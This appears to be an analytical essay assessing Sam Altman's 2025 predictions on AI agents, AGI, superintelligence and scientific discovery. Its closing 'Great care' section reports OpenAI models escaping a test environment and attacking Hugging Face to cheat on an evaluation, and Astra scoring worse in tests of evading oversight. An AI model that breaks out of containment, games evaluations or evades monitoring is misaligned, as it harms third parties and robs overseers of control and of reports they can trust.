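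Agents can also produce a lot in little running time. A ten-minute Codex run that renames a function across a large program may save an engineer an afternoon. So the low running time before June 2026 doesn't prove that agents had no effect on OpenAI's output in 2025. But most of its staff had not yet built their work around agents, which counts against a large effect. Companies with less enthusiasm for agents and worse access to them are unlikely to have done more.

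### How much is "material"?

If 10% of a company's staff write software and agents raise those people's output by 30%, the company's output rises by 3% (0.10 × 0.30), assuming it is proportional to labor. If only half the programmers use agents, it rises by 1.5%. These numbers are illustrative, but 30% is in the range of the gains in merges and releases described above.

| Company | Staff who write software | Programmers using agents | Rise in company output |
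|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 10% | Half | 1.5% |
| Ordinary firm | 10% | All | 3% |
| Software maker | 50% | Half | 7.5% |
| Software maker | 50% | All | 15% |

Even the lower figure is clearly material for the software maker, but the answer is less clear for the ordinary firm. A rise of 1.5% is about what a decent sales campaign or a mild winter might produce, and few people would say that it had changed what the company produces. An investor might disagree, because a small rise in sales can increase profit by a much larger percentage. If the firm sells $100 million of goods at a cost of $90 million, selling 3% more at no extra cost would raise its profit from $10 million to $13 million, or 30%.

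But that requires customers who want the extra output, and the app marketplaces suggest that such customers can be hard to find. It also requires that the company was limited by how much its programmers could do, which is usually not true of a supermarket chain. If many ordinary firms had seen their profits rise like this, presumably more than 39% of McKinsey's respondents would have noticed some effect from AI.

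The output claim therefore fails on the strong reading, which requires a change visible across companies in general. On the weak reading, it is more likely true than false. The growth in releases and new apps is evidence that more software reached the public, not just that programmers were busier, and some of the developers responsible surely work for companies. But the weak reading requires identifiable companies with clearly more or clearly different products, and these studies report averages over thousands of developers, so "materially", the boldest word in Altman's sentence, has the least support.

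### Weak agents or slow habits?

In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that AI changes the economy slowly because "the economy just has so much inertia". He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He added that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reported. He was talking about expectations for AI in general and did not mention his prediction for 2025, so he wasn't admitting that it had failed.

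He had said something similar about jobs in May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, which again was a different prediction from the one in *Reflections*. His explanation also differed slightly. He stressed that people care about dealing with other people. He had tried letting an AI answer his messages but had gone back to answering some himself.

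There is good evidence that habits affect how much people use agents. In June 2026 almost every OpenAI worker used Codex, compared with 17.3% of ChatGPT and Codex users at other organizations and fewer than 1% of individual users. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on the models' abilities, it would be similar wherever the same models were available. They compare agents to electric motors. Factories gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, when owners rearranged the factory floor around many small motors.

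OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, because it puts the blame on customers rather than the product. The comparison is also imperfect, since OpenAI's staff do an unusually large amount of the work that agents are best at.

Inertia is a poor explanation for 2025 in particular, because OpenAI's own staff barely used Codex for much of that year. They had the access and enthusiasm that other companies lacked, so they were mostly missing an agent worth using. Their use grew as the agents improved, though a training campaign helped. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of output tokens was close to zero in January 2026, then rose from about 20% to 75% within a month that spring. Since habits could change that fast, they were probably not the main obstacle a year earlier.

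Limited ability still explains part of the gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run the company's models. Outside OpenAI, most people with access to the same agents haven't tried them, so habit is a better explanation now than it was in 2025.

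## Did OpenAI know how to build AGI, and did it turn to superintelligence?

In January 2025 OpenAI had a training method that has since greatly improved its models. But Altman later named several things that were still missing, so the claim "we know how to build AGI" was too strong. OpenAI did turn to superintelligence, although for a while that work competed with many other projects.

### What would show that OpenAI knew how

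A company can know how to build something before it has built it, so the lack of an undisputed AGI nearly two years later doesn't prove Altman wrong. AGI in 2027 wouldn't prove him right either, because OpenAI might build it using ideas that nobody had in January 2025.

The source of the later progress matters more. OpenAI knew how to build AGI if it mostly had to scale up its existing method and solve ordinary engineering problems, but not if it first had to discover something, even if it had good reasons to expect the discovery. Outsiders can't see most of this work, so statements by OpenAI's leaders about what is still missing are useful evidence, especially since they have an incentive to play it down.

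### Why Altman was confident

Altman didn't give his reasons in the post, but the most likely one is OpenAI's recent success with reinforcement learning. A reasoning model such as o3 first learns to predict text, as earlier models did. It then writes out its reasoning on a huge number of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and other reasoning less likely. Over many rounds, the model picks up habits such as rechecking a step or abandoning a bad approach. It also tends to do better when it reasons for longer. OpenAI could therefore make its models more capable by using more computing power, both during training and afterwards.

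The o3 results of December 2024 suggested that this worked outside mathematics and coding too. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Altman called it "a North Star toward AGI". According to PYMNTS, he said that its creators would treat 85% as a pass, and that OpenAI's system had scored 87.5% with "no custom work, just out of the box".

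That score was impressive, but solving puzzles is very different from doing a job, and GPT-5, a later model, still failed nearly all the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. In January 2025 OpenAI knew how to make models much better at work that a computer can check, and Altman was betting that the gains would spread to everything else.

### What Altman said afterwards

Two weeks after the post, Altman asked fans to lower their expectations. Fortune (2025) reported that teasers from OpenAI employees had fed rumors that the company had already built AGI in secret. His request was consistent with the post, in which he had claimed only to know how to build AGI.

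Altman's later remarks are harder to reconcile with that claim. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he said that AGI was not a very useful term and that GPT-5 lacked the important ability to keep learning after its release. That December, according to The Independent, he predicted that the next big breakthrough towards superhuman AI would come when systems gained "infinite, perfect memory". Both remarks concern roughly the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. An employee with this weakness would need endless supervision, because they would never learn from their mistakes.

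Altman went further in a 2026 Forbes profile, saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He said AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* reproduces both quotes.

This is the most direct evidence against the AGI claim. A breakthrough is something nobody yet knows how to do, and if OpenAI still needed many of them in 2026, it presumably needed at least as many in January 2025. Altman's defenders can reply that people often say they know how to do something when no large obstacle remains, and in that loose sense he may have been right. But few readers of "confident we know how" would have guessed that so many discoveries were still needed.

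By the summer of 2026 Altman sounded much surer. In July he told one podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. He told another that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Fortune (2026) reported. The singularity is the point where AI starts to advance too fast for people to foresee what follows. In August he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that he would call AGI.

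OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term, which seems fair.

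In his most recent statement, on 1 December 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He was describing future models, so the remark doesn't show whether OpenAI has the internal system he told TIME to expect.

### How the answer depends on the definition

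| Definition of AGI | Met by December 2026? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields (*Three Observations*) | Probably | OpenAI's models prove major theorems, and Astra set new records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics |
| Works remotely as a first-rate software engineer (Bloomberg interview) | Not quite | OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models |
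| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | The best agents complete about 21% of freelance projects |
| Can generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors (reported Microsoft agreement) | No sign of it yet | OpenAI's annualized revenue, before any costs, is roughly $40 billion |

The revenue figure comes from ThePrint. By the charter's definition, which Altman most likely meant in the post, OpenAI has not built AGI, and its results in mathematics don't change this. TIME pointed out in January 2025 that AI already outperformed people in narrow domains such as chess and that the key to AGI is generality.

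### Turning to superintelligence

Altman wrote only that OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim" to superintelligence, which is easy to fulfill. Even so, the company's behavior in early 2025 fit that aim poorly. He later said OpenAI had worried at the time that revenue might not keep up with its huge purchases of computing power. As a hedge, it expanded into consumer apps and media, which could at least use the chips. According to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he blamed himself for spreading the company too thin and said it had since returned to its core business of providing AI.

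Altman made a clearer commitment in October 2025, when he set targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are steps towards superintelligence because an AI that does AI research can help build a better successor, which can then do the same, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" and was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to build it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI also spent money on this goal, training Astra in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 chips.

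Altman has been vaguer about when superintelligence will arrive. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things people cannot. In an essay OpenAI published for its tenth anniversary, he called it "almost certain" that the company would build superintelligence in ten more years. Doing things people cannot is a much lower bar than superintelligence, which may explain the earlier date.

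On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target. It defined an intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment.

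The objection is partly right. Heaven had reported the few-days standard six months earlier, so OpenAI didn't invent it at the last minute. But Heaven's article described an "autonomous" intern, and "under human direction" is a looser condition.

OpenAI's own data also leave room for doubt. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and tasks lasting a few days would probably need even more help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose outcome could be determined. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

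Real interns also need plenty of help, so the claim is believable on OpenAI's definition, but outsiders can't confirm it. The same problem will come up in March 2028 unless OpenAI says in advance what the automated researcher must do and lets someone outside the company judge whether it does.

### Faster scientific discovery

Altman wrote in his post that superintelligent tools could "massively accelerate scientific discovery". OpenAI's first big claim of this kind came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed that the model had only found solutions already in print, and called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Live in the Future. Altman was more careful on Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the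 Future of Intelligence*), where he said that GPT-5 offered the first "glimmer" of AI doing new science and that there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it".

He was about right. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in a top journal if people had produced it alone. This time Bloom co-authored the companion paper.

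More results followed in the summer, including one on a quantum computing question that the theorist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote about the problems in that batch, "I feel their importance in my bones."

By late November OpenAI's public collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 groups, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). An unreleased model had produced most of them after receiving about 4,000 open research problems. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Each published result took, on average, only about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

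### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of these results settles how fast a computer can multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that programs use in graphics, AI and many other areas. Multiplying two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns gives a third grid with *n*² entries. The usual method needs *n* multiplications for each entry, or *n*³ in total.

For centuries people assumed that this was the best possible. In 1969 Volker Strassen tried to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications and instead found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). The saving compounds for larger matrices, because a large matrix can be cut into four blocks and treated as a two-by-two matrix. Its product then takes seven products of half the size, each of which takes seven smaller ones, and so on. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by seven instead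 of eight, and the total grows as *n*^(log₂ 7), or about *n*^2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of *n* that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because there are *n*² entries to write down, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Growth in work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 8 times |
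| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known by 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI's exact answer, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

OpenAI's model settled the question with two proofs. The first, which OpenAI released on 2 October 2026, showed that a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, exists for multiplying matrices with complex entries. Several mathematicians soon reproved or extended this result, and Shpilka (2026) gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second proof, which OpenAI released on 24 November, showed that no method can have a lower exponent.

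Proving that no method exists is usually harder than finding one, since the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, a mathematician could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. The network would become smaller than a separate proof shows is possible, so the method can't exist.

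The proof also shows that, for every *n*, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For *n* = 10,000, that is half a billion. OpenAI supplied a computer-checkable proof of the exponent, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild passed two separate checkers.

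A result like this would have made any mathematician's career, and it is strong evidence that AI now speeds up discovery in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It won't make computers faster, though, because it describes how the amount of computation grows for enormous matrices, not how long the calculation takes on a real chip. Mathematics is also the science that best suits OpenAI's training method, since a program can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. The "abundance and prosperity" that Altman expected from faster discovery will depend mostly on sciences like medicine, where OpenAI has achieved less so far.

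### "Great care"

Altman also wrote that everyone would soon see how important it was "to act with great care". The biggest test of this came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release while it tightened security and monitoring. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

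The pause sharply reduced computing for this kind of training. Restrictions that followed in August had much less effect on the total. After early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI confined it to more secure systems, and the computing that Astra-class models used in the analyzed training fell by 59% in a week. But researchers shifted computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

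OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the pause ended, and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline serious. A more careful company might have fixed the problem before the release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, whose team builds these models, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In an October interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman said that his field had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's potential downsides were worth it.

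When OpenAI announced the research intern, it also admitted that it has not yet found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement that is "aligned", meaning the resulting AI would still do what people want. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough, and it did so for two weeks in July. It still aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028.
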